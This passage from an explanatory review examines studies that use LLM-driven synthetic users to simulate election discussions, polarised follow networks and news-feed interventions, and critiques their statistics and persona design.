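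Detectors have improved as well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 LLMs, none trained for the task, whether a person or an AI had written a text. Accuracy in identifying the source of the wording rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Current models also have recognisable styles. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the stories, news articles and op-eds written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

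These figures probably overstate how well such a detector would do on X. The texts in the human-or-AI test averaged 751 words, while a reply might be only 20 words, and most were not attempts to imitate a particular person. Even so, a newer detector may flag a synthetic user that an earlier one classified as human, so a claim that its replies are indistinguishable from human ones means little unless it names the detector.

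## Running a whole election discussion: Germany and Italy

A program that simulates a whole discussion has to write convincing replies and also determine which synthetic users are active, what they see and remember, and whether their opinions change. Sittar and colleagues built such a simulation from posts by German members of parliament and citizens' replies, but did not compare its output with a real discussion. Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, simulated discussion of the 2022 Italian election and compared it with real data. Most of the correlations between the two were not significant.

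### One round of the German simulation

In the German simulation, much as in the Trier study, one small fine-tuned model writes the posts and another writes the comments. In each of the 30 rounds, the program does the following with its 51 synthetic users:

1. It picks 20% of the users at random, about ten, to write posts. The prompt draws on the user's earlier activity, such as their last two posts.
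2. It picks 80% of the users, about 40, as possible commenters. In one version, the classifier described earlier picks the one user who comments. In the other, all the selected users comment on the recent posts.
3. In some runs, users also like or dislike the highest-ranked post.
4. It stores the new texts, which can then appear in later prompts, and updates the motivation and time budget of the users who acted.

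Sittar and colleagues assume that people use social media when they expect a higher reward from it than from staying away. The reward includes entertainment and reactions from others, and users estimate it from past sessions, with recent ones counting more. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve, turns the expected reward into a probability of logging in. Users also have limited time and energy, represented by two budgets. One shrinks with activity and recovers over time, and the other limits how much they can use in a single session. Someone whose comments got many likes yesterday would be likely to return today, but would stop after a few more comments.

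The published pseudocode does not apply this theory. It picks posters and commenters at random in fixed proportions, and likes are also random. It updates the budgets but never compares rewards or checks whether a user has any time left. The full program may do more, but the published steps don't show that expected rewards influenced the simulated users' behaviour.

### Fewer comments when time is limited

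The researchers ran the simulation 15 times. The table gives the average per run, with the lowest and highest counts in brackets. "Limits" means that time budgets and motivation were switched on.

| Condition | Runs | Posts | Comments | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, no limits | 4 | 133 (83–212) | 280 (169–354) | almost none | none |
| No history, limits | 2 | 79 (77–80) | 75 (27–122) | 9 | 6 |
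| History, limits, ranked feed | 3 | 58 (50–71) | 99 (89–111) | 16 | 21 |
| History, limits, chronological feed | 3 | 59 (55–63) | 125 (107–151) | 23 | 21 |
| History, limits, random feed | 3 | 62 (56–70) | 141 (140–142) | 34 | 31 |

Sittar and colleagues conclude that conversation history encourages people to take part. But the only two runs without history also had limits, so comparing them with the first row mixes the effect of history with the effect of limits. The two runs without history had fewer comments on average but more posts than the other runs with limits. Their comment counts also differed greatly, at 27 and 122.

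The limits had a more consistent effect. Every run with history and limits had fewer posts and comments than any run with history alone. A limit on activity should reduce both, so this result mainly confirms that the setting works.

The researchers also suggest that users with little time prefer liking to commenting. A simpler explanation is that one of the two published procedures has no step for likes. If the runs without limits used that procedure, they could hardly have produced any likes.

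The post counts don't quite match the published procedure either. Ten posts per round for 30 rounds would make 300, but no run had more than 212, and 12 of the 15 had fewer than 100. Something else must have prevented posts or ended the runs early.

Two settings determine much of the outcome in advance. The shares of posters and commenters are fixed, so a scandal or a dull week can't change how many people take part. The program also makes every user politically neutral, which removes the conflict between parties from the discussion. Sittar and colleagues found little hate in the generated texts, but because the users were neutral, this is weak evidence about German politics.

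### Y Social, a platform for synthetic users

The Italian study uses a simulator that Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2024) describe in *Y Social*. It works much like X, with posts, comments, likes and follows. Each synthetic user has an age, an education level, a political leaning, interests and a high or low value for each of five personality traits. The program activates a share of the users every simulated hour, based on when real Bluesky users are active during the day.

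The program then gives the LLM a list of possible actions and tells it to pick one at random, so a user's emotions are not meant to affect how likely they are to comment. If the LLM picks a post, it writes about topics drawn at random from the user's interests. If it picks a news item, the program fetches a headline and summary from a real news site, and the LLM writes the user's opinion of it. Other users can share the result.

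In a demonstration, a population of synthetic users that grew from 1,000 to 2,000 over 100 days debated politics. Rossetti and colleagues report that 80% of the users wrote more than 30 posts but only about 15 comments each. The researchers consider this normal for social media, but the most active Twitter users in the Pew sample described earlier wrote more than twice as many replies as original tweets. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram, points out that the demonstration includes no comparison with the real platform.

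*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison for a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Over 30 runs, the numbers of users and posts were close to the real ones, partly because the researchers had set activity levels from the forum's own data. But the simulation produced too many comments. Its posts were also more toxic than the real ones, while its comments were less toxic.

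These users also had no memory beyond the thread and interests the program put in the prompt. They returned to the same conversation partners less often than real people did. In a political discussion, that would weaken long-running feuds and alliances between regular commenters.

### Supporters of four Italian coalitions

Composta and colleagues started with 19 million tweets from about 618,000 accounts, collected around the September 2022 election. They determined party support from retweets of 471 elected members of parliament, counting anyone who had retweeted at least one of them as a supporter of the coalition they retweeted most. The four groups were the Right, the Centre-Left, the centrist Third Pole and the Five Star Movement.

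Each run simulated 100 users over 21 days. The users' coalition, activity and average toxicity came from the Twitter data, while age and gender came from general statistics on X. The researchers tested two uncensored Llama models, two feeds and two starting networks, one in which nobody followed anyone and one in which everyone followed everyone. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

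They put activity on a logarithmic scale to reduce the influence of extreme accounts. With a cut-off of 1,000 tweets for the most active accounts, a user with 1,000 tweets would get an activity value of 1, and a user with 30 would get log(31)/log(1,001), or about 0.5. If simulated activity is proportional to these values, a 33-fold difference shrinks to a twofold one. This would remove much of the inequality between the few accounts that dominate a discussion and everyone else.

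All simulated supporters of a coalition start with its official position on four topics: civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and the citizens' income, a benefit for people in poverty. For example, every supporter of the Right strongly opposes the citizens' income, and every Five Star supporter strongly favours it. This is a simplification, since real supporters disagree with their parties on some issues.

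During the day, active users post, comment, like and follow. In the evening, the LLM reads a summary of each active user's interactions. It rates the user's opinion on each topic they discussed, using five labels from "strongly supportive" to "strongly opposed", and explains the opinion in a sentence. Later prompts include this updated opinion. The published daily procedure has no news step, although Y Social offers one. The researchers list scandals and major public statements as possible additions.

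### Contact between parties, and toxicity

The researchers calculated what share of each coalition's replies went to its own supporters, then correlated the four simulated shares with the four real ones. For the smaller model, the median correlation was 0.85 with the default feed, which favours popular posts from followed accounts, and 0.6 with a random feed. For the 12 shares of replies between coalitions, the median correlations were only 0.17 to 0.4. Composta and colleagues conclude that the simulation reproduces contact within parties fairly well and contact between parties less well.

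The significance tests give better evidence of some match for contact between parties than for contact within them, even though the correlations are lower. The correlations for contact within parties are based on four values, so they have to reach about 0.95 to be significant, and 91% did not. For contact between parties, there are 12 values and the threshold is about 0.58. About a third of these correlations were significant, far more than the 5% expected by chance.

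Part of any match may come from the size of the coalitions, which the researchers copied from the data. The Right is the largest, so it would receive many replies even if users chose whom to answer at random. A correlation can also be high when the simulated levels are far from the real ones. Simulated shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would have a perfect correlation of 1 with real shares of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

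For toxicity, 97% to 98% of the correlations were not significant. This test is even less informative for replies within coalitions, because real toxicity was about the same in all four coalitions. When values are nearly equal, a correlation mostly measures noise. In the set-up that the researchers plot in detail, simulated toxicity differed between coalitions where real toxicity did not, and was far too high or too low for some pairs of coalitions. The synthetic texts also varied less in tone than the real ones, although the models were uncensored and each prompt specified a level of toxicity.

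### Opinions drift towards neutral

The researchers did not measure how real Italians' opinions changed during the campaign. They compared the LLM's updates with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula from 1990:

new opinion = *s* × average opinion of the user's contacts + (1 − *s*) × the user's starting opinion

Here *s* is how easily the user is influenced. If a user starts at −1 (strongly opposed), has an *s* of 0.3 and follows accounts whose average opinion is +0.5, the new opinion is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.55. The user moves towards the accounts they follow, but their starting opinion still counts in every update.

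With both methods, opinions tended to become more neutral over the 21 days. They changed gradually with the formula and in sudden jumps with the LLM. On civil rights, the LLM moved the Third Pole to full approval and left the other coalitions unchanged, while the formula moved the Right noticeably towards neutral. Composta and colleagues think LLMs have trouble with fine gradations, but their prompt allows only five labels, so even a perfect model could not have reported a small change.

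The similar drift does not show that either method is right about Italians. It appeared with both models, both feeds and both starting networks, so this set-up would be a poor way to test whether a new feed changes opinions. Composta and colleagues say such simulations are far from suited to quantitative prediction, and suggest longer runs and more realistic networks.

*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that synthetic users reproduced how opinions changed over time in two Twitter datasets. The synthetic users had the traits of real users and occupied those users' places in a copy of the real network. The traits contributed most to the result.

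### PoliticalSim: parliament without social media

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates more of the political system but leaves out online discussion. Synthetic voters with traits such as an income, a tax history and a religion read the parties' positions and vote. In a separate stage, synthetic legislators debate 100 invented bills, negotiate budgets with officials and hear from interest groups.

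The public influences politicians in two ways. Voters choose between parties, and legislators elected in a district consider how a bill would affect local industries. The formula for these legislators' interests gives the district a weight of 70% and the party line 30%. But voters do not talk to each other or answer politicians, and the published design has no step in which voters react to what parliament does.

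Onami and colleagues tested the voting stage on elections in seven countries. The best of four models identified the party that won the most seats in only two countries, Germany and Japan. Its ranking of the parties had a correlation above 0.6 with the actual ranking in four countries, including Germany and Italy. However, the simulated voters' prompts included the previous election's results, so a fair test would compare the model with a forecast that simply repeats those results.

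The researchers also removed one part of the legislative process at a time. Removing party discipline changed the outcome of 29% of the bills, more than removing any other part. Repeating the run with nothing removed would show how many bills change outcome by chance.

### Does a politician's topic change what citizens discuss?

None of the three simulations tests agenda-setting.

In the German simulation, the model that writes comments always receives a post to answer. If a post is about heating, the comments will be about heating too, because the simulation was built on the assumption that citizens respond to the topic of the post. Any of the 51 users can write a post with the model trained on parliamentarians and then a comment with the model trained on citizens, so there is no separate group of politicians. A topic could spread from one post to the next, but Sittar and colleagues do not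 report whether this happened.

The Italian simulation uses politicians' accounts only to label their supporters. It has no synthetic politicians, and all its simulated users discuss the same four topics. PoliticalSim has synthetic politicians, but its researchers supply the bills and campaign issues in advance.

A real test would run the same simulation twice, with a politician posting about nuclear energy in one run and immigration in the other. The citizens must be free to write about anything. The outcome would be the share of their later posts on each topic, excluding direct replies to the politician. A third run, in which an ordinary user publishes the politician's text, would show whether it matters that the author is a politician. Each run would need many repeats.

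Y Social could host such an experiment. In the version that Tomašević and colleagues used, reading a post can change a user's interests, so a topic can spread. But researchers write the rule for how interests change, and unless they fit it to data on how real people take up topics, the size of the effect will mostly reflect the rule they chose.

### Small errors over many rounds

When one round's texts go into the next round's prompts, small errors in the same direction, such as the excess politeness mentioned earlier, can build up. If every round removed 2% of the remaining disagreement between users, 45% of the original disagreement would be gone after 30 rounds. A test of single replies could easily miss an error that small.

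The German and Italian simulations feed their output back in this way. A false claim in a German post, such as the one about the American Rescue Plan, can reappear in later prompts. The published counts cover whole runs, so they don't show how errors develop. In the Italian simulation, each evening's opinion becomes part of later prompts, so the drift towards neutral may be an accumulated error. It may also be a normal result of people influencing each other, because the formula produced the same drift.

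In PoliticalSim, simulated voters vote, see the totals as a poll and vote again. Under proportional representation, voters have much less reason to abandon a small party, and the prompt did not name likely winners. Even so, all four models concentrated their votes after this single round of feedback. For one of them, the effective number of candidates, which is 2 when two candidates share the vote equally, fell from 4.84 to 2.44. Real voters may also follow a poll, but a tendency to join the majority would have a far stronger effect over 30 rounds.

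Running the same users without a discussion can separate influence from drift. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) does this with groups of ten synthetic users who repeatedly answered a questionnaire about subsidies for electric cars. Without discussion, all users with firmly committed personas stayed on their assigned side for 20 rounds in each of the five models tested. With discussion, 40% of the users played by Claude Opus 5 ended up off their assigned side. Those played by GPT-4.1 stayed in two camps, and the supporters of subsidies became more extreme. The runs without discussion also left out writing statements, so the change may come from writing as well as from reading what others wrote.

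When the simulated users were less committed, the opinions of those played by some models drifted even without discussion. The spread of opinions among users played by Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.47 to 0.14 when they only answered the questionnaire, and to 0.16 when they also debated. A researcher who ran only the debate would think the users had persuaded each other. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns against mistaking a model's failure to stay in character for a social effect.

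Interaction between models can enlarge or reduce an error. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had models play a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, and changed only the format of the persona. This shifted GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against opponents that followed fixed rules, and by 75 points when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. Interaction also enlarged the effect for a Claude and a Gemini model but reduced it for a DeepSeek model. Researchers therefore can't tell from a test of single replies how large an error will be once synthetic users start answering each other.

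## How persona wording produces polarised networks

The German and Italian simulations could not show how much of their outcome came from the platform and how much from the synthetic users. Two studies from the University of Amsterdam help to separate these influences. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg let synthetic users follow each other on a very simple platform. The users split into party camps, and none of six changes to the platform did much to prevent it. The researchers suggested that the basic design of social media might be at fault. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (October 2026), Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos kept the platform but removed a few partisan statements from the personas. Users then followed far more people from the other party.

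### A very simple platform

The 500 synthetic users in the 2025 study are based on participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of voters. Each persona lists one participant's age, income, religion, party and so on, and an LLM added an occupation and hobbies. At each step, the program picks a user at random and shows them ten posts, five from accounts they follow and five popular ones from other accounts. The user either reposts one or picks a news headline and writes a post about it. After reposting, the user sees the biography and follower count of the post's author and decides whether to follow them.

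Each run lasted 10,000 steps, which gave each user about 20 turns. By the end, users had about seven followers on average. The main results come from five runs with GPT-4o-mini.

To measure how far the parties kept apart, the researchers used the E-I index, which compares external ties (between parties) with internal ties (within a party):

E-I = (external − internal) / (external + internal)

The index is −1 when no ties cross party lines and 0 when half of them do. If 95 of 100 ties are inside parties and 5 go across, it is (5 − 95) / 100 = −0.9. Other researchers found that 21.5% of ties among American politicians on Twitter crossed party lines, which gives (21.5 − 78.5) / 100 = −0.57.

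The simulated networks averaged −0.84 on the index, so only about 8% of ties crossed party lines. The index does not adjust for party size. If 70% of users supported one party and everyone followed people at random, 42% of ties would cross party lines and the index would be −0.16. Party size therefore can't explain a value like −0.84, but it can affect comparisons between networks with different proportions of each party's supporters.

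Attention was very unequal too. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The most-followed user had 203 followers on average across runs, and 10% of the posts got 90% of the reposts.

Some of this inequality would arise by chance. There was only about one repost per post, so even if users reposted at random, many posts would get none and a few would get three or four. That alone would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 for reposts, and the same calculation gives about 0.2 for followers. The simulated values are well above both.

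The third finding is weaker. Users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and got slightly more reposts (0.09). Partisanship therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs there was practically no correlation. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the effect is modest but read it as a sign of a "social media prism", the sociologist Chris Bail's term for the way social media make politics look more extreme than it is.

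### Six changes to the platform

The researchers then tried six reforms that others had proposed, with five runs for each. Four changed which posts from unfamiliar accounts appeared in the feed, and two hid information from users.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (original platform) | 203 | |
| Newest posts first, instead of popular ones | 56 | Attention much more equal, but strong partisans gained influence |
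| Posts with few reposts first | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Posts from the other party first | 188 | Very little |
| "Bridging" posts first | 168 | Slightly more cross-party ties and less advantage for partisans, but attention slightly more unequal overall |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | Users reposted and followed more, but the network kept its structure |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Very little |

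Bridging posts are those that Perspective API gives high scores for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. Putting them first had the largest effect on segregation, but it only moved the E-I index from −0.84 to −0.74, which means the share of cross-party ties rose from about 8% to 13%.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to a feedback loop. Users find unfamiliar accounts to follow through reposts, and the accounts they follow supply much of what they can repost later. If people repost out of partisan feeling, the network will grow along party lines whatever the ranking rule. The researchers therefore suggest that real improvement may require a different kind of platform, though they call their findings a starting point rather than a definitive conclusion.

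Their results support this better for segregation than for attention. They describe the original platform as having no recommendation algorithm, but half of its feed consisted of popular posts from accounts the user did not follow. When they replaced those with the newest posts, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 and the top account lost almost three quarters of its followers. Selecting posts by popularity therefore caused much of the inequality on this platform.

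The researchers also treat the effects of their reforms as upper limits because they made each change more drastic than a company would accept, but this is doubtful. The four feed changes applied to only five of the ten posts, and the other five still came from accounts the user followed, mostly from the user's own party. More importantly, the limit holds for real people only if synthetic users are at least as willing as they are to respond to something new. If a persona makes a synthetic user reject every opponent, showing that user more posts from opponents will achieve nothing, however well it might work on X.

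### Removing statements from the persona

Michailidis and colleagues tested the personas themselves. They give the example of a 32-year-old data analyst from California. In her persona, she loves Joe Biden and journalists, hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association, is slightly liberal and a strong Democrat, and voted for Biden in 2020. The persona also includes the national problems she considers most important and hobbies such as wine tasting.

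The loves and hates in the personas come from "feeling thermometer" questions, in which survey participants rate parties, politicians and groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A rating of 90 or more becomes "You love", and a rating of 10 or less becomes "You hate". A persona therefore includes hatred of the National Rifle Association if the participant rated it 10, but no opinion of it if the participant rated it 11.

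The researchers removed three kinds of statement, one after another:

1. loves and hates;
2. the statement of party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat";
3. the statement of whom the person voted for in 2020.

The most reduced persona still includes the user's ideology, main concerns, demographic details and interests, so it does contain political information.

Each synthetic user has two texts, a full persona and a public biography of up to 140 characters. The model receives the persona every time it makes a decision for that user, while other users see only the biography. The researchers first removed the statements from the biographies alone, then from both texts.

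They ran each setting ten times with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and GPT-5.4 mini. Each run had 500 users and 5,000 steps, except those with GPT-5.4 mini, which had only 200 users and 2,000 steps because of the cost. They used two feeds, one purely chronological and one that favoured posts from the other party. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini and the second feed, but the researchers report the same pattern for the other models and feed.

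### Polarised before the first post

Before the simulation started, every synthetic user answered a questionnaire on affective polarisation. One part used the feeling thermometer again. A person who rates their own party at 80 and the other at 20 has a party-warmth gap of 60 points. The average gap among synthetic users with full personas was 15 points larger than among the real survey participants whose answers the personas contained. The synthetic users had not yet read any posts, so the platform can't have caused the difference.

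The users also had to say whether supporters of each party were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean. With full personas, they attributed almost all the good qualities to their own side and almost all the bad ones to the other. Every synthetic Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every synthetic Republican said the same of Democrats. The survey has no comparable questions, but real voters are very unlikely to be this unanimous.

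When the researchers removed the statements of love and hate from the personas, the warmth gap fell to the level in the survey, but the users' judgements of character and their answers about whom they would follow hardly changed. Both became less one-sided only when the researchers also removed party identity.

### Who follows whom

The networks that formed afterwards depended heavily on the same few statements.

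| Persona | Party-warmth gap | Cross-party ties |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points above the survey | Almost none |
| Without loves and hates | Same as the survey | Still almost none |
| Also without party identity | Below the survey | Near Twitter's level for Republicans, too few for Democrats |
| Also without past vote | Further below the survey | Near Twitter's level for Democrats too |

Testing personas against a survey may not show how they will behave on the platform. The users in the second row reproduced the real warmth gap, so they would have passed a reasonable test of affective polarisation, but they still avoided almost everyone from the other party on the platform.

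The researchers took Twitter's level from two studies. *The national network of US state legislators on Twitter*, by Gopal, Kim and colleagues, covers more than 4,000 state legislators and is the source of the 21.5% figure. *Homophily, Group Size, and the Diffusion of Political Information in Social Networks*, by Halberstam and Knight, covers 2.2 million politically engaged users during the 2012 elections. According to Michailidis and colleagues, 33% of the liberals in that study followed conservatives, and 20% of the conservatives followed liberals.

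A network at the 21.5% level still has an E-I index of −0.57, with nearly four ties inside the parties for each one between them, so Michailidis and colleagues overstate the change when they describe it as a move "toward almost full integration". But the change is much larger than the 5 percentage points that the most effective platform reform achieved in 2025.

Removing the statements only from the public biographies made little difference, which fits the weak effect of hiding biographies in the earlier study. A stranger's biography matters much less than the persona the model is given for the user whose decision it is making. With a strongly worded persona, the model presumably finds enough partisan clues in the posts.

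Removing them from the full persona also weakened the link between partisanship and reposts, but it did not significantly change how often a user's contacts were connected to each other.

No version of the persona matched all the real figures. In the versions where synthetic Democrats followed enough Republicans to match the real figure, the warmth gap was too small. With the reduced personas, synthetic Republicans were also less likely than synthetic Democrats to follow the other side. This resembles the pattern in the 2012 data, but a field experiment on Twitter found that supporters of both parties preferred their own side equally.

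A match in the total number of cross-party ties could also come from two errors that cancel out. The full persona exaggerates a strong Democrat's partisanship, and the reduced one may give the model no sign that she is a strong Democrat. If so, the network could have the right number of cross-party ties but between the wrong people, as happened when DeepSeek imitated X users from their leaning alone. Comparing the cross-party ties of strong and weak partisans would help check this. Michailidis and colleagues advise against treating any of their versions as the correct persona.

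### Why a few statements matter so much

The proposed explanation is salience, meaning how prominent a matter is in someone's mind. Survey participants give opinions even on matters they rarely think about. Someone may rate the National Rifle Association at 5 and forget about it a minute later. The persona turns that rating into the instruction "You hate the National Rifle Association", and the program repeats it to the model at every decision.

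To test whether other interests would weaken the effect of politics, the researchers added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest. Political segregation stayed the same in every version. But as the researchers removed political statements, users sorted themselves more by their view of soccer, though this rise was uneven and they never sorted as strongly by soccer as by politics.

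The increase fits the explanation, because the soccer statement mattered more when it had less competition. But if the models gave every statement equal weight, loving or hating soccer should divide users about as much as loving or hating Trump. Politics seems to have an additional effect. The models may have learned from their training text that Americans choose their company by party, or the feed may have contained too little about soccer for users to react to. The test also added only one sentence to a long description, and a persona with 20 detailed interests might behave differently.

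An independent experiment suggests that the pull towards same-party ties comes from the models. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (2024), Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues had six models choose friends from a list for each of 50 personas. (Homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar people.) The personas had a gender, age, ethnicity, religion and party, but their descriptions did not say what they loved or hated. In the more cautious of the two realistic versions of the experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo's cross-party friendships were 66% rarer than if friends were chosen at random, compared with 47% for Halberstam and Knight's Twitter users. GPT-4o and the larger Llama model produced no cross-party friendships.

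When the researchers prompted the model to give reasons, its answers included party in 87% of cases and religion, the next most common reason, in 43%. Adding interests did not help, because the model generated stereotyped ones. It gave an interest in "social justice" to 62.5% of the Democrats and 0.2% of the Republicans. The hobbies that an LLM added to the personas in the 2025 platform study could also have contained political clues.

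This experiment had no feed or reposts, so LLMs can produce a segregated network without Larooij and Törnberg's feedback loop, although the loop could still add to the segregation. Salience can't fully explain exaggerated partisanship, because models also exaggerate it when they imitate people using those people's own posts, as in the study of 1,186 X users.

### Are the Twitter figures a good target?

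The personas describe a cross-section of American voters, but neither Twitter study covers one. State legislators follow each other partly for work, and a Democrat on a transport committee may need to know what its Republican chair says. But legislators also have reasons to avoid being seen with opponents, so it is unclear whether the share among ordinary users would be higher or lower than the legislators' 21.5%.

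Halberstam and Knight chose users who followed politicians and classified the users by the parties of those politicians. They warn that such users may be especially keen to follow like-minded people. According to UC Davis' *Most Twitter Users Do Not Follow Political Elites, Researchers Suggest*, only 40% of more than 1.5 million users followed any of some 2,500 prominent politicians, pundits and news outlets. Those who did chose accounts from their own side about 90% of the time.

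If less political users have more cross-party ties, a simulation that matches these benchmarks is still too segregated. The full personas would then be even less realistic than they look, and the case for the reduced personas would be weaker.

A further problem is that the figures of 33% and 20%, as Michailidis and colleagues word them, are shares of users who follow the other side, not shares of ties that cross party lines. If every liberal followed 99 liberals and one conservative, all liberals would follow the other side, but only 1% of their ties would cross party lines. The paper also compares the two figures with a third quantity, the share of synthetic users who say they would follow an opponent, which was 46.0% for Democrats and 22.4% for Republicans with the most reduced persona.

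The two datasets are from 2012 and 2020, when Twitter had different owners and a different feed. They are good enough to show that having almost no cross-party ties is unrealistic, but not to choose between a persona that gives 18% and one that gives 25%.

### What remains of the 2025 conclusion

Törnberg co-wrote both papers. Larooij and Törnberg do not appear to have published a separate reply, so the second paper is the closest thing to one from the original team. In it, he and his new co-authors question whether the segregation in earlier simulations, including his own, reflects real platforms at all.

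This finding weakens the claim about segregation most. With the platform unchanged, milder persona wording raised the number of cross-party ties from almost none to roughly the number on Twitter. Posting, reposting and following therefore do not necessarily produce a near-total split. Larooij and Törnberg had repeated their original simulation with a Llama and a DeepSeek model and found the same patterns, but those runs could not reveal the problem because they used the same kind of persona. Some segregation remained with the milder personas, as it does on the real Twitter, and the feedback loop may contribute to it.

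Persona wording has little effect on how unequally attention is distributed. Michailidis and colleagues did not measure this inequality, but a system that shows people what is already popular will concentrate attention whether users care about politics or soccer. However, the chronological feed showed that the inequality results largely from ranking, so it does not support the argument that ranking is a minor cause.

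The finding that partisans have extra influence is the least secure of the three. The effect was already weak, and it shrank when the personas became less partisan.

People who want to reform a platform most need to know whether the six changes would still do so little with milder personas, but the later study was not designed to test this. Putting posts from the other party first might fail because people reject them, which would be a useful warning, or because the personas were written to make simulated users reject them. Other simulated interventions with LLM users, such as the news experiments in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), raise a similar question.

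In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests an idea, stronger checks when it is meant to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it is meant to guide policy. By this standard, the 2025 study is a good source of hypotheses, but its explanation needed a test with different personas, and its pessimism about reform still needs one.

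Ye and colleagues also show that the platform's design can affect the results of such simulations. In their network of 100 synthetic users with fixed views on AI regulation, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded users from 54% to 57%. Changing how much the users remembered, or how often they were active, had no significant effect. An exaggerated persona could easily hide an effect as small as that of the longer feed.

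### A checklist for personas

Michailidis and colleagues end with eight recommendations for researchers who build synthetic users from descriptions:

1. Publish the exact text of the persona and the rules for turning survey answers into statements, including cut-offs such as 10 and 90.
2. Report separately what the model reads about its own user and what other users can see.
3. State which parts of the persona are meant to direct behaviour.
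4. Remove the parts singly and in combination, and test the differences over repeated runs.
5. Reword the persona while keeping the data the same, and check whether the conclusion changes.
6. Compare the results with several real findings and report the failures as well as the matches.
7. Use several models, and report the size of each effect as well as its direction.
8. Vary whatever the conclusion is about.

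The fifth recommendation goes beyond the removal experiment by allowing a statement to stay in the persona in a milder form. "You gave the Republican Party 8 out of 100 in a survey" contains more information than "You hate the Republican Party" and may have less effect on whom the user follows. The researchers also suggest building personas from interviews, since people mostly talk about what matters to them there, but they did not test this.

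The last recommendation, which applies to both studies, is to vary the platform and the personas together. The first study drew conclusions about platforms using only one kind of persona, and the second varied the personas but used only two feeds. Testing the original platform and its six changes with all four versions of the persona, at ten runs each, would take 280 runs. Larooij and Törnberg's runs took several hours each, so this would take one computer more than a month, or ten computers a few days.

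## Testing changes to the feed and to news exposure

The persona experiments don't show whether simulated citizens can forecast how real ones would react to a new feed. One way to test this is to simulate a change already tried on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, from November 2026, simulates adding extra news to the feed, and its results roughly match those of a field experiment on YouTube. An earlier simulation of a Facebook voting experiment also got the direction right, but its main effect was ten times too large. In both cases, the researchers knew the human result before they started.

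### News outlets as supplied text

For the news study, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 15,000 users, each with an age, a gender, an education level and an invented name. The personas give no party or political views, so the study can't show whether Republicans and Democrats would react differently to more news.

In each of 20 steps, a user received a feed of 40 real Twitter posts, newest first, about 10% of which were political. The user could like, repost or comment on posts and follow their authors, but could not write new posts. Each user remembered the last five steps. The program drew every feed at random from a fixed pool, so following an account did not change what the user saw next. It also meant that users could not influence each other, unlike those on the minimal platform in the previous section.

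The pool contains 435,273 posts from about 12,000 general accounts and 32,039 posts from 35 news accounts, such as Reuters, NPR and the Wall Street Journal. The researchers chose these outlets for high reliability and low partisan bias, and counted all of the outlets' posts as news, including those from the entertainment site Vulture.

The outlets are therefore text in the feed rather than agents that choose what to cover. On the real X, a feed that favoured news would give outlets a reason to post more often or write sharper headlines, which the simulation leaves out. The program also redated posts from different years to the same three days of May 2023, so the users weren't following a real sequence of events.

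### Five versions of the feed

The researchers assigned users at random to an unchanged feed or one of four altered ones. Extra news posts replaced other posts, so the feed stayed at 40 posts in total. The main outcome was the number of likes, comments, reposts and follows involving news.

| Feed | News posts in the feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
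| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 2.5 | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added, shown as posts by celebrities | 2.5 | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 4.5 | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 2.5 | 1.618 | 40.8% |

All four changes had a statistically significant effect, but the roughly 277,000 observations all come from one model, so the small margins of error apply to GPT-4o-mini and not to the public. Adding two news posts to the feed increased reactions to news about eightfold. Much of that increase came from the larger supply of news. The feed had almost five times as much news as an unchanged one, so even users who treated all posts alike would have reacted to news about five times as often.

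The analysis covers only the 13,835 users who acted at least once. If the five groups started out equal in size, this excluded about 18% of users with the unchanged feed but 4% to 6% of those in the other groups. Leaving out inactive users makes the unchanged-feed group look slightly more active than it was, so the analysis probably understates the effects slightly.

Moving news to the top had by far the largest effect, but this may be mostly due to the posts' position. In the unchanged feed, 70% of all actions went to the first three posts, and the post in first place got the same response whether or not it was news. If the three places shared those actions equally, any two posts in first and third place would together get about 47% of all actions. The news posts got 41%, and two adverts or false rumours might have got as much.

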